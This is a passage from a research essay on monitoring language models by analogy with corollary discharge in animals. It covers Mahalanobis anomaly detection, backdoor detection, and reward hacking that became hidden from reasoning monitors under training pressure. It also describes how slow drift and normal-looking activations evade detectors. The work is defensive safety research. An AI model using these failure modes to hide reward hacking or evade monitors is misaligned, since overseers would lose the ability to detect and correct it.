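In the dilemmas, GPT-5.2's forecast of its considered answer was much closer to that answer than its immediate reaction was. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to its later decisions, but asking for a forecast may simply have made it weigh the dilemma more carefully. Their analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, gives some support to this explanation. With the forecasting prompt, that model's attention spread more widely over the text, which they suggest leads to a more careful analysis.

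### The similarity objection

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) argue in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that models predict each other better the more alike they are. Suppose, in an invented example, that one model predicts another correctly 30 percent of the time when they agree on half of all questions, and 40 percent when they agree on three quarters. A model agrees with itself on every question, so this trend alone would put its self-prediction at 50 percent, and a score of 50 percent would not show that it has private knowledge of itself.

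Song and colleagues tested this by comparing models' judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. A model's judgements track the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, and they tracked its own no better than this pattern would predict. Similarity may also partly explain the results of Binder and colleagues, who deliberately chose pairs of models that behaved differently. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves best and attributes this to each model's access to its own learned abstractions. He does not think these results show that models are explicitly aware of their own processing.

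Singh and colleagues describe a test whose results similarity cannot easily explain. Researchers trained models to make choices according to randomly chosen preferences, then asked the models for those preferences in a separate conversation. Untrained models' guesses were unrelated to the right answers (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01), so common sense did not reveal the preferences. However, the training may have taught the models facts about their preferences along with the preferences themselves. The models could then report their preferences accurately by recalling those facts, without observing how they decide.

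Newer results on private access conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) supports it, reporting that others predicted a model's behaviour better from the model's own explanation of its answer than from an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison of self-trained and cross-trained models with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found that neither model had an advantage in predicting itself.

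*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, predicted how often other models would behave in certain ways better than those models did themselves. When both had records of the models' past behaviour, the models' predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with the results, and Claude Sonnet 4's had a correlation of 0.28. The models reached only 0.24 even when they saw the exact test questions. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed.

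### A predictor that changes with the model

For a monitor, the prediction's accuracy and its independence from the fault matter more than whether self-knowledge is private. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever Llama's self-prediction was wrong would give false alarms on about half of all normal answers. It could instead flag only answers to which the model had assigned a very low probability, but it would then miss any change that produced plausible answers.

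Independence is the harder requirement, as another experiment by Binder and colleagues shows. After training GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, they changed that behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions included. On prompts where the behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 percent of the time.

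Binder and colleagues take this as evidence of introspection, but it is a weakness in a monitor. If the prediction changes along with the behaviour, there is little prediction error to reveal the change. A frozen copy of the earlier model would keep predicting the old behaviour, so the change would show up as a prediction error. If Song and colleagues are right that similarity explains the advantage, using a frozen copy would not reduce accuracy, because it should predict the unchanged model as well as the model predicts itself.

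### Measuring the distance from normal

A model can also reach an ordinary answer in an unusual way, which no prediction of its answers would reveal. Mechanistic anomaly detection therefore looks at activations. A detector learns what they look like on inputs that people trust, and flags large departures without assuming anything about the cause. One common version has four steps:

1. Run the model on trusted inputs and record the activations at a chosen layer.
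2. Compute their mean *μ* and their covariance matrix *Σ*, which records how much each activation varies and how each pair varies together.
3. For a new input with activations *h*, compute the Mahalanobis distance, *d* = √[(*h* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*)].
4. Raise an alarm if *d* exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and four trusted inputs give (13, 13), (7, 7), (11, 9) and (9, 11). Both means are 10. The variance of each activation is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 5, and their covariance, the average product of the two deviations, is (9 + 9 − 1 − 1) / 4 = 4. If a new input deviates from the means by *x* and *y*, the formula becomes

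*d*² = (5*x*² − 8*xy* + 5*y*²) / 9

An input at (14, 14) has *d*² = 32/9, so its Mahalanobis distance is 1.9. An input at (14, 6) has *d*² = 32 and a distance of 5.7. Both are the same straight-line distance from the mean, and checking each activation separately would not distinguish them. The Mahalanobis distance distinguishes them because the two activations usually rise and fall together, and the second input breaks that pattern. Like the robot monitors that divide an error by its expected spread, it gives more weight to deviations in directions where the trusted data vary little. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) cites work on image classifiers in which the Mahalanobis distance beat straight-line distance.

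If two activations follow a normal distribution, the probability that a trusted input exceeds a threshold *t* is e^(−*t*²/2). A threshold of 3.03 therefore gives false alarms on 1 percent of trusted inputs, and only (14, 6) would exceed it. Real activations are not exactly normal, so a developer would do better to choose the threshold using trusted inputs that were not used to calculate *μ* and *Σ*. The score is also a measure of surprise, because the negative log probability of the activations increases linearly with *d*². *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) notes this relationship and applied the method to each layer of an early language model.

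An example with two activations makes the method look more sensitive than it is. A model with 7 or 8 billion parameters typically has 4,096 activations at each position in a layer. In the ideal case, *d*² for a normal input averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. A shift of five standard deviations along a single direction adds only 25, which is well within the ordinary variation. With two activations, *d*² averages 2, and the same shift would be obvious. A detector that adds up deviations in every direction can therefore miss a large change in one of them.

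### Results on models with a hidden quirk

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test for such detectors, using models trained to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. The detector learned only from Alice's easy questions, then had to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. This imitates a situation where people can check a model's work on easy problems but not on difficult ones.

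In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) suspected that detectors were partly recognising the names. They replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each, fitted the detectors on four of the Alice-like names, and tested them on the last 12 names of each kind, which usually made detection harder.

They scored detectors by the probability that a quirky case gets a higher score than a normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. The Mahalanobis distance of the activations averaged 0.816 in Mistral 7B and 0.741 in Llama 3.1 8B. These averages conceal large differences between tasks, as the mean and best scores across all their detectors show:

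| Task | Mistral, mean | Mistral, best | Llama, mean | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Populations of cities | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

Llama had learned the quirk for populations and sentiment, so there was something to detect, but the average detector did no better than chance. The population result may have another cause. The right answer was always "true" for Alice's easy questions and never for her hard ones, so the trusted examples were a poor guide to normal behaviour on the test.

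A different formula would probably not have helped much. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores correlated at 0.97 and 0.99 with those of two other activation-based methods. Detectors that estimated how much each part of the model contributed to the answer were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, and sometimes did modestly better than chance where the activations revealed nothing. But simply combining the two kinds of information did not improve the results.

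Even the averages are too low for a monitor that must find rare events. If the scores for normal and quirky cases followed Gaussian distributions with the same spread, a detector with Llama's average of 0.741 would catch about 8 percent of quirky cases at a false positive rate of 1 percent. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may suit low-stakes uses, such as picking out training examples to inspect more closely.

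### Unusual activations and unexpected ones

The Mahalanobis detector compares every input with the same mean, so it can flag an unusual prompt and miss interference that moves activations to values common in other contexts. A forward model would score only how far activations differ from those it predicts from the context.

For example, suppose that in the four trusted inputs used above, the first activation comes from an earlier layer and the second from a later one. The best linear prediction of the later activation is then 10 + 0.8 × (earlier activation − 10), and the residual has a standard deviation of √(5 − 4²/5), or 1.34. For a false positive rate of 1 percent, the thresholds are 3.03 for the distance and 2.58 standard deviations for the residual.

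| Earlier and later activation | Distance from normal | Predicted later activation | Residual, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 and 14 | 1.89 | 13.2 | +0.60 |
| 14 and 6 | 5.66 (alarm) | 13.2 | −5.37 (alarm) |
| 12 and 8 | 2.83 | 11.6 | −2.68 (alarm) |
| 20 and 18 | 4.47 (alarm) | 18 | 0 |

In the last row, the earlier activation is far from its usual value, as it might be with a strange prompt, but the later one matches the prediction exactly, so only the fixed comparison raises an alarm. At 12 and 8, neither value is unusual, but the later one does not fit the earlier one, and only the prediction detects this. The two scores are closely related, because *d*² is the squared residual plus a term for how unusual the earlier activation is. For 12 and 8, that is 7.2 + 0.8 = 8. Predicting from context removes the second term, which an odd prompt can raise by itself.

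A predictor of this kind would detect interference only where it enters the network. If someone adds a vector at layer 20, the activations there no longer follow from those at layer 19. But layer 21 processes the altered activations normally, so predicting its activations from layer 20's gives no error. The learned predictor in the robot arm had a similar problem once contact had affected its inputs.

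An operator can predict a model's activations more exactly than any animal can predict its own sensations, by running the recorded tokens through a trusted copy of the model. The two sets of activations should match apart from small rounding differences. Any larger difference would reveal an injected vector, at whatever layer it was added, but checking every run this way would take considerably more computation.

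This method would fail on the quirky models, because an exact copy has the same quirk and computes the same activations. To detect a quirk learned in training, the predictor has to be trained only on trusted behaviour. It will then also treat harmless behaviour as surprising if the trusted examples did not include it, such as answers to difficult questions when the examples covered only easy ones.

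### When training changes what the monitor reads

In the electric fish, learning shrinks the residual by improving the prediction. Training an AI system can also shrink it by changing the channel that the monitor reads. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an example from a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended.

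*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage reporting that, during training, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in a model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. A monitor that searched the reasoning for such terms would have indicated a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

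If the 26 percent increase also applied to the hacks themselves, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126. The number the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while the number it did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the training process had no access to the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning, rather than training in general, caused the decline, though the evidence comes from one small run and one comparison. Activations could be vulnerable in the same way, since rewarding a model for keeping its activations close to the trusted mean would teach it to produce ordinary-looking activations whatever it was doing.

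## What the cases share, where they differ and what carries over to AI

The detectors that monitor a language model's activations have an incoming signal, a prediction and an alarm, but no command or copy of a command. The table divides each case into the same parts, and "Empty" marks the parts that are missing in language models.

| Case | Command | Copy of the command | Predictor | Incoming signal | Comparison | Use of the error |
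|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cricket singing | Song rhythm | One pair of interneurons | None | Own song and outside sound | None; the gate weakens both | None |
| Electric fish sensing prey | Electric pulse | Granule cells firing at different delays | Learned negative image | Electric fields in the water | Addition in the electrosensory lobe | Reveals prey, adjusts the synapses |
| Fruit fly turning | Turn | Signal of unknown origin | Disputed: graded or all-or-none | Motion of the scene | Before the steering reflex | Corrects unintended turns |
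| Monkey moving its eyes | Eye movement | Pathway from midbrain to frontal cortex | Shift of the remembered target | None needed | None | None |
| Monkey turning its head | Head turn | Reaches the cerebellum | Probably the cerebellum | Balance organs and neck | Expected against actual neck feedback | Steadies the body, guides relearning |
| Person touching their own skin | Reach or press | Inferred from behaviour | Expected touch | Pressure on the skin | Partial subtraction or scaling | Sets how strong the touch feels |
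| Person speaking | Speech | Signal from motor to auditory cortex | Expected sound | Own voice | In the auditory cortex | Helps to correct the voice |
| Robot arm | Motor torque | Number in the controller | Equations of motion | Joint positions | Momentum observer | Stops the arm |
| Signalling agents | Chosen symbol | Kept in the network's state | Not needed | Echo of the symbol | Learned in training | Prompts another message |
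| Language model asked about its own words | Sampled token | **Empty** | Earlier activations that favour some words | Text so far | When someone asks | **Empty**, apart from the answer |
| Language model with an injected concept | **Empty** | **Empty** | **Empty** | Altered activations | Against what is usual | **Empty**, apart from a report |
| Detector outside a language model | **Empty** | **Empty** | Average of trusted activations | Activations | Distance from the average | Raises an alarm |

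The animals' mechanisms have little in common beyond a signal that leaves the motor system and changes processing elsewhere. This signal does not carry a prediction in the cricket, nor does it cancel anything in the monkey's eye-movement system.

Language models hardly need a copy of the command when they generate text, because each sampled token returns to the model unchanged as input. But when an agent runs a program, its command does not contain the result, and a forward model of the tool could flag a result that differed from the one it predicted.

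### Published versions of the analogy

Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, list corollary discharge as one of five kinds of brain circuit whose principles are not central to current AI. They leave open whether such circuits are essential to intelligence or accidents of evolution, and accept that engineers may not need many of the biological details. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a roadmap of ways neuroscience could make AI safer, covers much broader approaches, such as training AI on brain data and using neuroscience methods to interpret networks.

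Two works apply the idea to language models more directly. *Why Simulator AIs Want to Be Active Inference AIs* suggests that a model could learn to recognise its own words as more of the text it encounters is its own. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) compares invented facts to the brain mistaking an internally generated signal for outside evidence. Language models have no output stage that separates the two, so Hintsanen adds a check outside the model.

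### Gating

A gate needs only the time of an action, so it is easy to reproduce in software. It is best suited to controlling permissions. While an agent works, the software could refuse to treat any text as the user's approval unless it came through the user's own connection. That rule would probably have stopped the coding agent that wrote itself a message and then obeyed it. The evidence for the rule comes from ordinary engineering, and the remaining work is to ensure that no text can bypass it.

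Hintsanen's gate blocks answers instead. It runs each question through the model three times as written and once reworded, checks how much of the answer's vocabulary appears in the supplied documents, and blocks the answer if the average support is too low. In GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the gate reduced unsupported answers from 30 to 18 percent and blocked no answerable question. When two documents contradicted each other, however, it let through 70 percent of the answers it should have blocked, because GPT-4o kept giving the answer from the same document. Telling GPT-4o to abstain when the evidence was insufficient removed all the unsupported answers, but the model then also refused one in ten answerable questions.

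Gating is a poor choice for detecting intrusions. The cricket's gate removes about 70 percent of outside sound during a chirp, and if a monitor likewise ignored activations during routine operations, an attacker could avoid detection by acting then.

### The learned negative image

A negative image could remove routine alarms. If a nightly backup always causes the same burst of unusual activity, a monitor that had learned the pattern would stop reporting it, and other events would be easier to notice. The electric fish is good evidence for this use, since cancelling the sensory input from its own pulse helps it detect prey.

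The fish also learned to cancel a pulse from the experimenters' equipment, and a monitor that learned in the same way would cancel the activity of an attacker who always struck during the backup. Negative images therefore suit noise and wear, where nobody is trying to hide. For anything else, someone would have to check what the monitor has learned to cancel. That check is at least possible in software, because the negative image is a record of everything the monitor cancels.

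### The conditional forward model

Detecting unexpected internal computation requires a predictor that takes the context into account. Such a predictor could flag activations that do not follow from the prompt without also flagging prompts that are merely strange. Language models often confuse these two cases when asked about their own activations.

The nearest published system is *AERIC* (2026), which looks for harmful turns in a dialogue by reading the activations a model already produces as it writes. One component measures how far the reply drifts towards unsafe content given the prompt. *AERIC* separated harmful from harmless dialogues better than the best streaming guard model in the comparison. It also avoids repeatedly running a second model during generation, which added 79 to 217 percent overhead for three existing guards.

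*AERIC* detects a known kind of harm, though, so its success does not show that a predictor of normal activations would detect an unknown one. Researchers still need a learned predictor that is precise enough to detect a small change among thousands of activations and has been tested on interference that was not used to design it.

### The uncancelled signal

Monkeys seem to keep a record of their total motion as well as the prediction error. The equivalent for AI is a record of the activations themselves, which investigators could examine after an alarm or reanalyse if the predictor turned out to be wrong.

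*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) shows that such a record can be useful. After Gemma 3 27B had answered a medical question, the researchers ran the model again on the whole exchange, and a second network translated its activations into words. The translation exposed instructions that someone had inserted, even when the answer gave no sign of them. Another model then judged the translation against a list of dangers, so the result covers only known types of attack.

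The practical obstacle is storing the activations. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per layer produces 131,072 numbers for each token. At two bytes per number, the activations for a 1,000-token answer take up about 262 megabytes. An operator could save only the text and recompute the activations later, but if a vector was injected during the original run, the recomputed activations would lack it. The operator therefore has to save at least a compact summary of the activations during the original run.

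### Attribution to self or other

Attribution, which would help to establish who wrote a message or caused a change, is the weakest candidate for transfer to AI. Even in people, a failed prediction does not explain why a voice seems to belong to someone else. *An Enactivist Approach to Human-Computer Interaction* (Hila, 2025) describes a rival account in which the sense of agency depends on how well a person's practised skills meet the demands of the situation, rather than on a precise match between prediction and feedback.

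A model can often identify text it generated by checking its context. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models correctly identified every word they had generated, because the words were still in their context when they were asked. They were less consistently accurate on words that someone else had presented, mostly because they had misread them.

There is no good evidence yet that models can identify what has been injected into their activations. In Lederman and Mahowald's tests, even the models that detected an injection usually could not identify its content. Like a robot's controller, an AI monitor would need a second source of evidence to identify the cause of a change, and rerunning the computation could provide it.

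### Harm that the monitor predicts perfectly

A comparator detects whether an outcome was predicted, not whether it was right. If a model has learned a harmful behaviour, an accurate predictor of the model will predict that behaviour too, so the comparator will not flag it.

The reverse error also occurs. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) describes a language model trained on the activity logs of honest employees in a simulated organisation. The model's anomaly score is the average surprise per token. Because the logs contain calendar and personality fields as well as actions, a high score may have nothing to do with what the employee did.

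The best reply is to make the predictor represent trusted behaviour rather than the model as it is. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) ask whether trusted examples can account for an output. They credit the general aim to 2022 work by Christiano and Xu. They make many slightly altered versions of the model's weights and record how each alteration affects that output and the outputs on trusted examples. Outputs that depend on the same parts of the network get better or worse together.

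They tested this on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and sets off with a trigger. A backdoor must not disturb ordinary performance, so it tends to rely on directions in the weights that hardly affect the trusted examples, and the correlation is weak. In language models, a backdoored case scored higher than a normal one with a probability of at least 0.98, even when the attackers had disguised the activations. If the scores follow the idealised distributions assumed for the quirky models, a detector at 0.98 that wrongly flags 1 percent of normal cases would catch about 72 percent of backdoored ones, compared with 8 percent for the quirky Llama models.

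This answers the objection only for harm that is absent from the trusted examples. If the same flaw shaped those examples too, the monitor would treat it as normal. Reviewers therefore have to judge right and wrong themselves when they choose the examples, because a comparator can't. The backdoors were also artificial, and harmful behaviour that emerges gradually in training may share more of its mechanisms with ordinary behaviour.

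### Exact records and exact reruns

An animal predicts its sensations because it has no log of its commands and cannot repeat a moment to see what should have happened. A computer can keep a log and rerun a computation, so one objection is that an AI does not need such predictions. The objection is correct for the authorship of text, where developers should check the record of sampled tokens instead of asking the model what it wrote.

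Activations are hard to reproduce exactly. *DiFR* (2025) cites a study in which one prompt, run 1,000 times on the same software with the most likely token chosen at every step, produced 80 different outputs. The usual reason is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. With rounding to whole numbers after each step, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Graphics processors add up long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and the number of requests they process together.

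Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that results were identical to the last bit once these conditions were fixed, except in a few routines where parallel threads add to the same number in whatever order they finish. Most of the conditions stay the same from run to run, so the operator mainly has to log one extra number per step, the number of requests in the batch. Cankaya also reproduced the results of several types of Nvidia processor with a program that needs no graphics processor, so an auditor could check an operator without owning the same hardware.

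Where such records exist, a rerun is a better test for injected vectors than any learned predictor. A predictor can still check every run with little compute, while reruns may take so much that an operator has to sample. If the operator reruns a random 1 percent of requests and an attacker alters 100 of them, the chance of rechecking at least one altered request is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. For a single altered request it is 1 percent. A predictor based on trusted behaviour can also flag a backdoor, which a rerun would miss because the same model would reproduce it.

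### Learning to accept an intruder

A predictor that keeps learning will eventually learn to predict a persistent disturbance, and so stop flagging it. Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, simulated an agent that gradually went from choosing safe tools 75 percent of the time to 15 percent, without breaking any rule. One detector compared the agent with its own recent history. Its score peaked at 0.388 and fell to 0.270 within 38 steps, although the agent had not returned to its old behaviour. A second score, measured against a frozen snapshot from the start, kept rising, but it crossed its threshold only after 206 steps of drift. Fernandez expects the first score to approach zero in a long run, but the simulation stopped well before that.

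Freezing the predictor is therefore a good defence, but a frozen predictor can become outdated. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) tested detectors on data from industrial plants, with thresholds set so that 1 percent of the training data exceeded them. On one dataset, four of the five detectors later raised alarms during 78 to 80 percent of normal operation, because normal operation had changed. Hourly updates improved four of the seven combinations of detector and dataset that a diagnostic check had marked as outdated, but made all eight of the others worse. A long attack could still become part of the updated baseline.

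*Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) proposes, as a compromise, keeping flagged events out of the new baseline until an expert has reviewed them. This protects the baseline from events that raise an alarm, but not from a change too slow to raise one. The operator should therefore also keep the original predictor and compare each update with it, so that a series of small changes shows up as one large difference.

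A frozen predictor can still receive corrupted inputs. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) gave simulated walking robots a fixed forward model and gradually corrupted their sensor readings. The detectors missed drift below a sharp threshold, and none caught drift that oscillated around zero, even at the greatest strength tested. One type of robot often fell over before any detector responded. The forward model used the same corrupted readings it had to check, so an AI monitor should take at least part of its input from records that the fault cannot affect.

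### Faults that the monitor shares

A monitor inside the model can fail together with the model. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had language models judge risky or incorrect actions in four sets of coding and tool-use tasks. The models more often failed to report these actions when they had just produced them in the same conversation than when a user presented the same actions in a new one. Merely telling a model that it had written an action did not cause this bias. Moving the review to a new conversation is therefore a simple partial remedy.

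A model's stated confidence is also an unreliable guide to its errors. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports that the confidence expressed by models with 7 to 15 billion parameters did not reflect their reasoning errors, though the models could correct an error once someone inserted words of doubt where it occurred. The network may still contain information about its errors. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that the errors a model could correct were identifiable from its activations but not from its outward behaviour. This favours using a separate system to read the activations rather than asking the model.

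Training a model to predict itself could also change the states it is predicting. In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (2024), researchers gave networks the extra task of predicting some of their own activations and expected this to make the networks simpler. The reasoning, given in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), is that simple, regular states are easier to predict. If that is right, a model could reduce its prediction error by simplifying its states, and a falling error would not mean that the predictor had improved.

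The predictor should therefore be outside the model, and its error should never be used to train the model. Even an outside monitor may share the model's blind spots if it is built from the same model or trained on the same flawed examples. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also note that attackers can craft inputs that cause harmful behaviour while the activations look normal, so their method does not rely on activations.

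### A proposal: one monitor with two comparisons

The following proposed design combines the frozen reference from Fernandez, the exact rerun from Cankaya, the trusted examples from Lyons Keenan and colleagues, and the review of flagged events from *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data*. Nobody has tested this combination.

1. During every run, the software records the tokens, the source of each token, the hardware and software settings, and a compact summary of the activations at several layers. It subtracts nothing from this record.
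2. A frozen predictor outside the model estimates each layer's summary from the text and from the summary of an earlier layer. Developers train it only on runs that people have reviewed.
3. The monitor divides each prediction error by its expected spread and raises an alarm above a threshold.
4. After an alarm, and for a random sample of other runs, a trusted copy of the model repeats the computation under the recorded settings.
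5. Developers update the predictor only with reviewed runs, and they keep the original version for comparison.

The two comparisons together can narrow down what happened in a run:

| Error of the frozen predictor | Rerun | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Matches | Ordinary run, or a fault that the trusted examples share |
| Large | Matches | The model's own computation, but unfamiliar: a new kind of task, a strange prompt or a learned quirk |
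| Large | Differs | Interference during the run, or wrongly recorded settings |
| Small | Differs | Interference that looks ordinary, or wrongly recorded settings |

Runs in the second row would go on to the attribution test of Lyons Keenan and colleagues, then to a person. The interference in the last row would show up only in the random sample.

A test should include normal runs, harmless but strange prompts, injected concepts, random vectors and models with backdoors. The developers should fix the threshold before they see any of the abnormal runs, and a separate team should design some of the interference. To show with 95 percent confidence that the false positive rate is below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 harmless runs, including the strange prompts, without a false alarm. They should also increase the strength of an injected vector very slowly over many updates of the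 predictor, to test whether the comparison with the original predictor catches interference that the updated one has learned to predict.

The testers could also borrow a control from Wu and Xiao, who gave some agents feedback from an unrelated game. Here the predictor would receive the text and earlier-layer summary from a different run. If detection hardly got worse, the predictor would only be measuring how unusual the activations were, without using the context.

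The most important comparison is with the Mahalanobis distance, which ignores context and takes less computation. If the frozen predictor were no better than that distance at distinguishing injections from strange prompts, the forward model would add nothing, and developers would do better to use the computation for more reruns.
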